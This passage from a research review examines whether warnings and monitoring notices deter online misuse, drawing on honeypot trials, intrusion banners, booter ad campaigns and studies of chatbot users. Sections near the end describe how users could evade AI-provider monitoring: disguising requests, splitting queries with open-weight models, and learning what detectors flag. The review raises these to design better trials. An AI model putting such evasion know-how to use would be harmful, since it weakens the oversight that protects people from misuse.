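Fourteen of the 20 people said they had never seen an online warning. Those who had seen one closed the page, clicked back or ignored the warning. One remembered messages telling him that he might be accessing illegal images, and said he "carried on."

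These interviews show that some people ignore warnings, but they can't show what proportion do, because people who stopped after a warning weren't arrested and so weren't interviewed. Suppose 100 men see a warning, 80 stop for good and 20 carry on. If the police later catch six of the 20 and researchers interview them, all six will say that they ignored the warning, although it stopped 80 of the 100 men who saw it.

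All the men in the sample had volunteered for a course about their offending and then for the research. They may have been more remorseful than most offenders, or more willing to say that a better warning would have stopped them. The sample also leaves out people who were never caught, some of whom may have been more careful about risk.

The men's accounts of how they thought about risk are more useful. Five said they had chosen their methods partly to avoid detection. One had stayed away from sites that charged money because "there was a greater risk of being caught that way". He had adapted to the risk without stopping, as in restrictive deterrence. Several said they had worried about detection at first, but less as time passed and nothing happened. Some also said that excitement or arousal had stopped them thinking about the risk, which fits the weak effect of threats on people acting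 in the heat of the moment.

When asked what might have stopped them, seven men mentioned warnings about their access. One imagined a message saying that the sender knew who he was and where the search was coming from. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a message would have to make detection seem like a real possibility and spell out the consequences. An AI company could give such a warning more credibly than most websites, since it often knows who its users are. But the men were guessing, after their arrest, how they would have responded to a message they had never received.

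### Threat, rule, interruption or help

A single warning may have several parts. The honeypot warning about illegality interrupted people on their way to the site and contained both information about the law and a threat of arrest. Comparing it with messages that lacked some of these parts gives some idea of which ones mattered.

An interruption alone can lead some people to reconsider. Twitter's prompt contained no threat or offer of help, yet people changed or dropped about three in ten of the replies that triggered it. But most offensive replies are probably impulsive, so a pause may do little to deter someone planning a fraud over several days.

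A threat does not seem essential, even for deterring more serious conduct. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users attempting to access ‘barely legal’ pornography*, a later honeypot trial with 474 participants, compared a deterrent message with two that encouraged men to seek help. Three quarters of the participants who saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with between 35 and 47 percent of the groups that saw one. Even the less successful offer of help was followed by a large drop in attempts, though the extra click may again account for part of the drop.

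However, a triggered message can suggest detection whatever its wording. Someone who sees an offer of counselling right after typing a search learns that the software recognised the search. Several people who rang the helpline after seeing Pornhub's warning feared they were on a watch list or would go to prison, although the warning had directed them to an anonymous service. A gentle message may deter some people by frightening them, but these trials can't show how many.

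Stating the rule could help people who don't know it. A quarter of the men in the interviews said they had kept viewing certain images because they did not understand that the images were illegal. In the first honeypot trial, the warning about illegality did about as well as the one about police tracking. But the illegality warning also mentioned arrest, so the result does not show that stating the law works without a threat.

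Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024) summarises University of Kent studies in which participants ranked possible search warnings. They thought messages about illegality or harm would best stop further searches, and messages about relieving distress would best encourage people to seek help. These are predictions about other people's behaviour, and the honeypot trials do not clearly support the first.

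The newest large experiment measured only one behaviour, whether people sought help. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where software hides users' locations. Over 140 days in 2025, Ahmia blocked more than 3 million searches for child abuse material and showed a warning each time. About 12 percent of the warnings led to a click on a link to anonymous help. Every message tested did better than a neutral one, so the wording had some effect beyond the interruption itself.

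After a redesign that also rotated the messages, the click rate rose from about 9 percent to 16 percent. This suggests that repetition had made the Pornhub warning less effective, although other changes in the redesign may have contributed. A click does not mean the person stopped searching, and some people may have clicked out of curiosity. Protect Children also surveyed more than 6,000 people searching for such material. Three quarters of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour, but that figure would include people who thought about it briefly and carried on.

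### Standing, personal and triggered notices compared

No experiment above tested all three kinds of message on the same people, and the behaviors measured ranged from posting a joke on a science forum to trying to enter a pornography site. The effect sizes therefore can't be used to rank the three kinds of message.

| Kind of message | Where | Main result | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | r/science | Newcomers' comments about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules | 29 days |
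| Account warning | Twitter | 10% less hateful language | One week, with no longer-term effect found |
| Account warning | Pigg Party | Women 11–22% less likely to commit a violation; no clear effect on men | 12 weeks |
| Triggered | Twitter | 6.4% fewer offensive replies | Six weeks, with a weaker response to each repeat |
| Triggered | Fake pornography site | 48–62% tried to enter, against 73% without a warning | One visit |

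A standing notice looks the same whether or not anyone enforces it, but an account warning or a triggered message, like the review message Christakis proposes, is evidence to users that the monitoring works. Triggered messages also appear while users are deciding what to do. The r/science notice had some of this advantage over a sentence in a privacy policy because it was at the top of the page where people were about to comment.

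A notice shown to all users also reaches people with lawful requests, such as a woman who wants to find a tracker on her own phone. Fewer lawful users see a message that appears only when a request looks suspicious. But if the software mistakes her question for an attempt to spy on someone, the message seems to accuse her personally, which may put her off more than a general notice would.

Chatbots also differ from these websites because they already refuse harmful requests often. A refusal interrupts the user and shows that the system has detected a problem with the request. Adding "staff may review this conversation" to a refusal might therefore achieve little more if the warnings in the honeypot trials worked mainly by interrupting people. The extra sentence could matter a good deal if they worked mainly through fear of detection, because a refusal alone doesn't tell the user that anyone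 else will find out. An AI company could test this by adding the sentence to a random half of its refusals and comparing what users attempt over the following months, including reworded requests.

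## Warnings shown to computer intruders

Computer intruders have already committed a crime by the time they see a warning, and they often know how to hide their activity. Criminologists have tested whether a monitoring notice changes what intruders do next. The results looked modestly encouraging at first, but less so after a computer scientist checked who was reading the notices.

### Banners on decoy computers

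In these experiments, researchers connect a decoy computer, called a honeypot, to the internet and wait for someone to guess the password. Some intruders, chosen at random, then see a banner saying that the system is monitored. The decoy records how long each intruder stays and what commands they enter.

*Restrictive deterrent effects of a warning banner in an attacked computer system* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes the original experiment, which ran at an American university in spring 2011. Each decoy computer rejected between 150 and 200 password guesses before letting the intruder in. The banner, about 85 words long, threatened criminal and civil penalties and said that the university recorded what users did and might give the evidence to the police.

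Over two months, intruders got into 86 decoy computers about a thousand times. The warning banner shortened their visits, but it did not make them leave within the first five seconds or reduce the number of return visits. At any given moment, first-time intruders who had been shown the banner were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had not. Across all visits, the banner raised the rate of leaving by 29 percent. It also shortened visits in a second experiment with 502 decoys, though its effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with faster connections.

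Maimon and colleagues interpreted the shorter intrusions as restrictive deterrence, meaning that the intruders still broke in but spent less time where someone might be watching. A shorter intrusion isn't necessarily less harmful, because copying a file of passwords may take only a second.

Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that the warning banner made intruders with ordinary accounts less likely to look through files or change who could open them. It had no such effect on intruders with administrator rights, who control the whole machine and can do the most damage. The banner had no statistically significant effect on intruders as a whole, according to *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of his research. An effect that appears in one subgroup but not in the full sample could easily be due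 to chance. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, took the findings to mean that the banner does not deter intruders.

Other experiments gave little support to the original result. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, analysed 478 attacks on decoys at a Chinese university. The decoys showed a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. The researchers expected threatened intruders to start by checking the system for signs of danger. About 62 percent of those who saw either threat did so, compared with 61 percent of those who saw no message. Only one of the study's 36 comparisons was statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. Howell and colleagues note that some intruders may not have been able to read the message, and that the most cautious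 may have left without typing anything, which would have excluded them from the sample.

They also describe an earlier study by Wilson's team in which a banner reduced the use of commands during longer first visits. CrimeSolutions reports that the same study found no significant deterrent effect. Both descriptions could be accurate if the effect appeared only in the longer visits.

In *Who Are You?*, Smith (2017) tested a much more personal warning on decoys at an Israeli university. The message asked intruders who they were, showed them their own internet address and recent activity, and told them to disconnect. One of the men in the British interviews thought a similar message might have stopped him from viewing illegal images. But in more than 60,000 sessions, Smith's warnings made no significant difference to how often intruders listed or downloaded files, deleted them, or shut down programs.

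The only clear difference was that 8.3 percent of warned sessions included a command that lists earlier commands, compared with 0.3 percent of unwarned sessions. Some intruders may have run it to check what the decoy had recorded, or the decoy's own software may have run it to display that record.

Smith's 60,000 sessions came from only 1,429 internet addresses. The average of 42 sessions per address is more typical of a program than a person.

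### Who was reading the banner?

*Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (Steinmetz, 2017) criticised Testa's experiment partly because its method could not distinguish people from programs. *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* (Vetterl, 2020), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, investigated this problem in two year-long studies.

In one of them, he repeated Maimon's experiment on the same American university's network from June 2018 to June 2019. He added a third group of decoys that displayed nonsense Latin exactly as long as the warning. If the warning works because intruders understand the threat, the Latin should have no effect.

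| Message | Decoys entered | Visits | Rate of leaving, first visits | Rate of leaving, all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning | 144 | 1,102 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Nonsense Latin | 133 | 1,669 | 1.06 | 1.50 |

The rates are relative to decoys with no message, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For first visits, Vetterl's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 for the relative rate with the warning, which contradicts Maimon's finding that the rate more than doubled.

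The result for all visits is less decisive. The estimate of 1.38 is higher than Maimon's 1.29, but the interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4, so Vetterl's data can't rule out that the banner shortened visits. The better evidence against deterrence is that the Latin text, which would not scare anyone away, did at least as well as the warning on this measure.

However, a program might disconnect because it can't process a long message. Vetterl illustrates this with Mirai, a malicious program that infects devices such as home routers and whose source code has leaked. Mirai stores up to 256 characters of a computer's reply at a time and searches them only for symbols, such as a dollar sign, that usually mark where a user can type. A more crudely written program might cut off a 609-character banner before reaching the symbol and disconnect because it didn't find one. In the data, this would look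 the same as an intruder leaving because of the warning.

Vetterl also recorded whether anyone was typing, and in 3,619 of the 3,795 visits (95 percent), nobody was. Some programs request only the result of a single command, and the decoy doesn't send them the banner. The other 176 visits came from 25 internet addresses.

The experiment's design also favoured programs over human intruders, since hardly anyone types 150 passwords by hand. On 154 of the 410 decoys, the password that worked began with "1" or "a", which suggests that programs were trying passwords from lists in alphabetical order.

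Vetterl ran his other study to count how many intruders were human and ask those people about their motives, not to test a warning. For a year from October 2017, 50 decoys at Cambridge displayed a prompt to type the digit 5 to anyone who guessed a password. Of 23.3 million connections, 78,493 reached the prompt, and 99 of those typed the digit.

The decoys then showed these 99 visitors a message saying that they had entered a honeypot and inviting them to take a survey of 44 questions, with optional personality tests. Four opened the survey and none finished it. Visitors had little reason to spend half an hour on a questionnaire from the people who had just trapped them. The count of 99 may be too low, because some people may have left when they saw the unexpected test. Today the same test could make the count too high, because an AI agent could easily type a 5.

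According to Vetterl, both Maimon's and Testa's teams acknowledged that requiring so many guesses favoured software, but assumed that a person would take over once the software got in. His data suggest that this happens only occasionally. Automation may have increased since Maimon's experiment in 2011, but Vetterl cites research published that year in which only 153 sessions, out of more than 550,000 attempted connections, were likely to involve a person.

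Vetterl concludes that warning banners have no deterrent effect. His evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these experiments mostly measured the behaviour of programs. He could not analyse visits with typed input separately because they came from too few addresses, so we still don't know whether a banner would deter a human intruder. He suggests testing this by posting the decoys' passwords on criminal forums, where people are more likely to find them.

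### Advertisements aimed at people

The British police have tried warning people before they commit a computer crime. Sites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers appear to be young video game players.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the growth of attacks on British and American targets, setting both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend lines had slopes of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope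 fell to −0.1.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing but did not fall much. Collier and colleagues estimate that growth resumed after seven or eight months.

Booter users tend to tell one another that the attacks are harmless and more or less legal. Collier and colleagues believe the advertisements worked by undermining this story among newcomers, not by making people afraid of getting caught. They say the campaign may not have affected people who were already buying attacks. If they are right, the advertisements worked like the plagiarism tutorial, by explaining a rule to people who did not know it or did not take it seriously.

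The pause may have other explanations. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) points out that the agency was also visiting suspected offenders at home and running workshops for them during this period. A police visit is far more personal than an advertisement and may have had more effect. A British court also sentenced a 19-year-old over a large booter called vDOS just before the campaign began, and attacks on British targets were about 20 percent lower than expected for three weeks. The sentencing could have contributed to the start of the pause but probably not to the rest of it.

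Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, using six other countries for comparison. Five of the seven had no statistically significant effect. Attacks rose by 30 percent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese one.

These results weaken the evidence that the British advertisements worked, but they don't show that advertisements are useless. The estimates were so imprecise that a 27 percent fall in Denmark was not statistically significant. The researchers also had to group attacks by the victim's country, because they did not know where the customers were. In records from one booter, only 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that is typical, a campaign that stopped a fifth of Dutch attackers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10 percent, which this method would probably miss.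 Some of the later advertisements also appealed to social disapproval instead of the law, while all the British ones were meant to deter.

Closing booters had a clearer effect, at least for a while. In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domain names. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks were then about a third lower than expected for ten weeks. Police seized around 60 more domains in December 2022 and May 2023, but the market recovered quickly, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025).

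### The person behind the program

AI systems also receive requests from programs. Someone who wants 10,000 fraudulent emails is more likely to write a program that requests them through the API than to type each request in a chat window, and a notice shown in the chat window doesn't appear in the API. On-screen notices are therefore least likely to reach the people who misuse the service on the largest scale.

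A notice might deter the owner of a simple program, though not the program itself. The owner has to open an account, pay for it and get an access key before the program can run, so the AI company has a few chances to tell him that it checks requests for misuse. If the company later suspends the key, the program stops working and he will probably read the message explaining why. An AI agent, however, could open the account and read the notice without the person who faces the penalty ever seeing either.

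Sending many requests also makes detection more likely. Suppose each harmful request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the account banned. Someone who types ten has about a 1 percent chance of being banned, while someone who uses a program to send 10,000 is almost certain to be. The real risk could be much lower if the requests are alike and the filter misses every one for the same reason.

The owner may also treat bans as a business expense. If he makes 500 units from each account before the company closes it, and a new account costs him 20, he will keep opening them. If identity checks or a deposit raise that cost to 600, he will lose 100 on each account. The higher cost deters him even if he ignores every notice, because he will discover it himself.

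A company that tests a notice also needs to keep automated programs from distorting the results. One account sending thousands of automated requests could outweigh hundreds of people, so the company should count accounts rather than requests and analyse automated accounts separately. If it tests a warning sentence in its refusals, the refusals without the warning should include a neutral sentence of the same length, like the Latin text Vetterl used.

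## Evidence on AI users who know they are watched

Nobody appears to have published a randomised or before-and-after test of whether a monitoring notice reduces chatbot misuse. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv, limited to papers from 2025 on, and five general web searches found none. The searches did not cover news archives or the medical database PubMed, and an AI company may have run such a test without publishing it.

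Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also consists of case studies. Because these case studies describe misuse that occurred, they leave out anyone a warning stopped.

One case suggests that some people who worry about being detected on social media worry little about being monitored by a chatbot's maker. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to help run social media profiles. The people behind them also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to stay hidden on social media and what they knew about the platforms' detection systems.

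Researchers have studied AI users who knew someone might look at their work or chats, but mostly when the use was allowed.

### A warning about AI detection

Tabach came closest to testing a monitoring notice, in an experiment published in April 2026. Twenty-one people each used a chatbot to help write opinion pieces on remote work, one for and one against. Twelve saw a yellow banner saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their final text and that the score would go into the research data. The other nine saw none.

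Tabach scored each text from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched something the chatbot had written. The median was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others, so the typical writer in both groups pasted in an answer almost word for word.

Next, 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54 percent of the time. Tabach calculates that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 experiments.

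That calculation treats the 1,999 judgments as independent, but they concern only 41 texts, each of which appeared in about 98 comparisons on average. If one writer happens to have a chatty style, a hundred judges may notice it, and the calculation counts this as a hundred pieces of evidence about the warning. Tabach acknowledges the problem and plans a better analysis.

A single writer also accounts for much of the result. This person was in the warned group, never sent the chatbot a message, and wrote the two texts that judges chose 72 and 76 percent of the time. Without those texts, the warned group's share falls to 52 percent. Even if all the remaining judgments were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The banner may have persuaded this writer to avoid the chatbot, and leaving the texts out would then hide a real effect. But some people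 would never have used the chatbot anyway, and with only 21 writers, the result depends heavily on which group those people are assigned to.

Tabach put odd-numbered participants in one group and even-numbered ones in the other, rather than assigning them at random. Many were friends or classmates, so somebody who knew the order could have steered a particular person into a particular group. There is no sign that this happened, but a random draw would have ruled it out. The analysis also leaves out people who quit before finishing, and the banner could have influenced who quit.

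The warned writers spent a median of about 11 minutes on each piece, compared with 9 for the unwarned writers. Tabach concludes that the warning pushed people towards using the chatbot either more heavily or not at all. The evidence for heavier use is weak. The warned group's sessions contained 61 percent more text on average, but its median session was slightly shorter, so a few long sessions explain the difference.

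The banner also threatened no penalty, and Tabach encouraged everyone to use the chatbot, so the study did not test misuse. If the effect is real, most warned writers kept using AI but handed in text that looked less AI-generated. If people misusing a chatbot responded the same way, they would be hiding their misuse rather than stopping it.

### Workers whose use of AI was visible

In a larger experiment with money at stake, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to classify images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide which 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers learned that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

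Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when this was private and 26.2 percent when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. This modest difference is the best evidence so far that AI users behave differently when they know somebody can see what they do.

However, the people in Almog's experiments cut back on a use of AI that was helpful and allowed. They did so even though Almog had told them that evaluators would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people also used the AI less when others could see it, although no money depended on the impression they made. Embarrassment may therefore be enough to reduce use, but these people were worried about looking unsure of their own judgment. A man asking how to spy on his former partner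 has different worries, so he may not respond to being watched in the same way.

Online research panels provide evidence closer to rule-breaking, because researchers often don't want participants to use AI. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports an experiment in which 720 people were paid to summarise scientific abstracts and randomly divided into nine groups. An estimated 27.6 percent of the group with no restrictions used AI. This fell to 15.9 percent when people were asked directly not to use it and saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. A vaguer request to summarise "in your own words" had no significant effect.

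People who knew that researchers were studying ChatGPT use on such platforms were no less likely to use it. This is only a correlation, and those people may have been more interested in AI. But it does not support the idea that knowing about monitoring is enough to change behaviour.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, told everyone who took their survey that they would record what people typed and clicked. They still flagged 8 percent of participants on the platform Prolific as probable AI users, and 84 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Because every participant received the notice, we can't tell whether it reduced AI use, but AI use was clearly still common on Mechanical Turk. The basic survey did not forbid AI, and Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless.

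Breaking even an explicit ban on AI use may carry almost no risk. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared people's ChatGPT histories with their records of paid work on Prolific. In 60 cases with a payment decision, someone had used ChatGPT on a study whose instructions prohibited it. The researchers running those studies had approved and paid for all 60.

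In the basic model, p × s was close to zero, so a notice could have worked only by making people believe in a risk that hardly existed. Students also seem to disbelieve such warnings. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, telling students that teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect, while telling those already caught that they were on a watch list cut further attempts by at least 65 percent.

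### Shared accounts and privacy panels

People who share a chatbot account know that others can read their chats, because everyone with the password sees the same history. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 such users in South Korea and interviewed 36 people.

The interviewees described censoring themselves. Some wrote more formally, avoided personal subjects or deleted their chats. Others opened separate free accounts for private questions. One wanted to ask the chatbot to tell a fortune from a birth date, but didn't because other people on the account might see it.

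These changes concerned lawful disclosure, not misuse. Sharing the account broke OpenAI's terms of service, but the interviewees mostly described hiding things from relatives, friends and colleagues rather than from OpenAI. Some preferred sharing with strangers because friends made them more self-conscious. If that is typical, a notice about anonymous reviewers might inhibit people less than the thought of a relative reading their chats.

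The interviewees' own snooping is better evidence about deterrence. Thirty of the 36 admitted looking at other people's chats, even though the most common rule in shared accounts was to respect privacy. Those who censored their own chats because others might be looking often snooped too. Opening a chat usually left no trace, and Song and colleagues report that people came to believe they wouldn't get caught.

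The study can't show how much sharing an account changed anyone's behaviour, because it relied on self-reports and had no comparison group with private accounts. Its participants came from the researchers' own contacts, social media and university communities, so the proportions may not apply more widely.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed behaviour directly, but in only ten computer science students. The students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails. A few days later, they did similar tasks with a version that added a privacy notice. Whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names or social security numbers, a panel identified these details and gave them the option to remove or disguise them.

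*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study of a privacy panel with ten students. In the first session, nobody disguised any details, and eight students gave no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, eight used the panel to hide at least some details. Some of the change could have come from practice, because every student used the panel in the second session. Seven participants said that the panel or the study had made them more cautious, but they said so soon afterwards, and a lasting change would be harder to achieve.

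Here too, users changed what they lawfully disclosed. The panel helped them protect information and carried no threat. But users also learned from it what the software could detect. After seeing the panel, four students began removing sensitive details before pressing send. Only one tried to find details that the panel could not recognise.

That is good for privacy, but people could learn to hide misuse in the same way.

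### What fewer flags could mean

If an AI company makes its monitoring notice more prominent and then flags 20 percent fewer users, it can't tell from its own figures whether the notice deterred misuse.

The example below uses invented figures for a service with a million users. At first, 2,000 people misuse it. The software flags 1,200 of them and misses 800. It also flags 300 lawful users by mistake, such as a novelist writing a murder scene. In total it flags 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of users.

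| After the notice | People misusing the service | Flagged | Missed | Lawful users flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 500 people stop misusing AI | 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 500 people move to another service | 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 1,200 |
| People hide their misuse better | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 300 | 1,200 |
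| Lawful users avoid sensitive subjects | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 0 | 1,200 |

Any of the four changes would produce the same 20 percent fall, but only the first is deterrence. The last is a pure chilling effect, which would look like a success on the company's chart even though misuse had not changed. A real notice would probably cause a mixture of all four.

Xu and Malkin faced a version of this problem when they disabled copying and pasting in one Mechanical Turk survey, because these were their main evidence of AI use. They estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants may have used AI, compared with 84 percent in the ordinary survey, but it is unclear how much AI use actually fell. About 14 percent of the responses had no record of typing, which suggests that some participants had tampered with the monitoring.

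Flags are also a poor measure of harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks, monitoring systems flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the AI was about to refuse. These requests are still attempts, so they belong in a measure of deterrence, but a monitoring notice that stopped only those requests would prevent very little harm.

Counts of banned accounts can also change sharply from one period to the next, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The company reported 1.45 million bans for the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. If it had introduced a prominent monitoring notice on 1 January 2026, a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the notice had increased misuse almost eightfold.

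The number of bans also depends on how many people use the service, how hard the company looks for violations and which rules it enforces. Anthropic's description of the figure for the first half of 2025 mentions only violations of its usage policy, while later descriptions also include violations of its terms of service and its rules on where people may use its products. Bans for using the products in the wrong country are not evidence of whether monitoring deters misuse.

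### A trial that could tell the difference

A company could get a much better answer by randomly dividing its users into two groups. One group would see "staff may review conversations" beside the text box, while the other would have this information only in the privacy policy. The company would monitor both groups in the same way. A news story about an arrest, or an improvement in the filters, would then affect both groups and not distort the comparison.

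Researchers have already run this kind of experiment for another purpose. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), they randomly assigned people to see different labels about a flattering chatbot. The labels stayed above the chat for eight turns and changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them. A trial of monitoring notices should therefore measure whether users behave differently, as well as whether they feel watched.

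To detect concealment, reviewers would also have to read some conversations that the software had not flagged. In the example, deterrence reduces the number of people the software misses from 800 to 600, while concealment raises it to 1,100. The reviewers should not know which group a conversation comes from, since those who expect the notice to work may judge the warned group more leniently.

Random sampling alone would be slow because only about 0.08 percent of unflagged users in the example are misusing the service. Reviewers who checked 2,000 accounts would expect to find one or two cases. The company could instead run a second, more sensitive system over both groups. Suppose it flags 10,000 accounts per million users, including 600 of the 800 misusers the first system missed. Checking 2,000 of those accounts would turn up about 120 cases. The company would still need a smaller random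 sample of the remaining accounts to estimate how many cases both systems had missed.

Most of the people whose conversations staff read would have done nothing wrong. The company could limit the intrusion by removing names and showing reviewers only the relevant passages, but reviewers might then lack the context to tell whether someone was writing a novel or planning a murder.

Even a perfect review of its own service would not show the company whether someone had stopped misusing AI or switched to another service. At the start of the trial, it could ask randomly selected users in both groups to share their later chat histories from other services. People sometimes agree to such requests. In a study by Sehgal and colleagues, 425 of 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories also shared their work records. But people planning a fraud are unlikely to volunteer, so the company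 would probably miss the users it most wanted to follow.

A study of monitoring notices should at least count how many people in each group stop using the service, and keep them in the analysis. If it looked only at users who were still active at the end, misuse could seem more common because the notice had driven away lawful users, or fraudsters could seem to have reformed when they had actually left.

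### How many users it would take

Misuse is rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose the software flags 0.15 percent of users without the prominent notice, as in the example, and the company wants to be able to detect a 20 percent fall, to 0.12 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect when there is none. It also wants 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

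n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of users flagged without the prominent notice, 0.0015, and p₂ is the share flagged with it, 0.0012. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The test would need about 235,000 users per group, or 470,000 in all. The company would expect to flag about 353 people in the group without the prominent notice and 282 in the group with it, so the result would depend on a difference of about 70 people.

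The required number changes quickly with the assumptions.

| Users flagged without the prominent notice | Fall to be detected | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 50% | 31,000 |
| 0.15% | 20% | 235,000 |
| 0.15% | 10% | 990,000 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 3.5 million |

The last row is the most relevant to serious misuse, which probably involves far fewer than 15 users in 10,000.

These figures cover only the comparison of flags. Without the prominent notice, the software would miss about 188 people misusing the service in a group of 235,000. If the notice deterred a quarter of them, it would miss 141. If reviewers could find only half of the people missed, the comparison would be between 94 and about 70, and the difference would not quite be statistically significant. A trial that had to separate deterrence from concealment would therefore need more users or very good reviewers.

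The calculation also assumes that the company counts people rather than requests. Even without automated programs, a few people can account for most of the total. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5 percent of workers (21 people) made 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of AI-assisted work would have been 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent.

A university would struggle to recruit 470,000 chatbot users, but a large AI company already has more than enough. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to Saha, so OpenAI could have run the trial on about one in every 1,700 of them.

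## Where watched users go instead

Even that trial would probably miss most of the people who move their misuse to another service, much as the Newcastle thieves moved to other bicycle racks.

### Ways out, and the traces they leave

A person who still wants help with a crime after reading a monitoring notice can try another provider or download an open-weight model, both of which are displacement. They can also stay and hide the misuse by opening a new account, switching to a private mode or disguising the request. Someone might combine these by asking a monitored chatbot the innocent-looking parts of a question and an open-weight model the rest.

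| Response | What someone could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider | Visits to each company's site | Why people moved, and what they ask there |
| Open-weight model | Downloads | How many people use each copy, and for what |
| New account | Accounts the company links to a banned user | Accounts it fails to link |
| Private mode | Private chats, while the company still stores them | Whether the notice prompted the switch |
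| Disguised requests | Cases reviewers find among unflagged chats | Disguises that also fool the reviewers |

Outsiders can count only visits and downloads, and downloads are a poor measure of how a model is used, because a curious student might use one copy for an afternoon while a gang uses another for a year. Only the AI companies hold the records needed for other counts, so the best measurements of displacement come from older cases in which people left a search engine or an online forum.

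### The rush to DuckDuckGo

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Many people learned for the first time that somebody might be watching what they did online. DuckDuckGo, which later surveyed Americans about AI chats, ran a search engine that promised not to store personal information.

DuckDuckGo's direct searches rose from an average of 1.8 million a day in May to just under 3.1 million on 17 June, according to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. The company's founder said in WHYY's *Companies promising online privacy see post-PRISM bump* that DuckDuckGo had taken 435 days to grow from one million searches a day to two million, but only eight more to reach three million.

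*'Privacy' search engines see jump after NSA row* (Lever, 2013) found no noticeable drop in Google's market share. Google users were making about a billion searches a day, so even if every one of DuckDuckGo's 1.3 million extra searches replaced a Google search, Google would have lost only about 0.13 percent of its traffic.

The increase probably outlasted the first few days of curiosity. Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020), in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, analysed DuckDuckGo's weekly traffic from January 2012 to December 2015 and found a strong, statistically significant increase, with a break in the trend in June 2013, according to a literature review by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. But the news coverage also gave DuckDuckGo a great deal of publicity, so some new users may have come because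 they had only just heard of it.

These searches show that a small minority of users will move to another service within days when it is free and takes seconds to reach. Most people stayed with Google, although some may have avoided sensitive searches there. Almost all of the searches were presumably lawful, so they are not evidence that criminals switch services.

### Two communities that left Reddit

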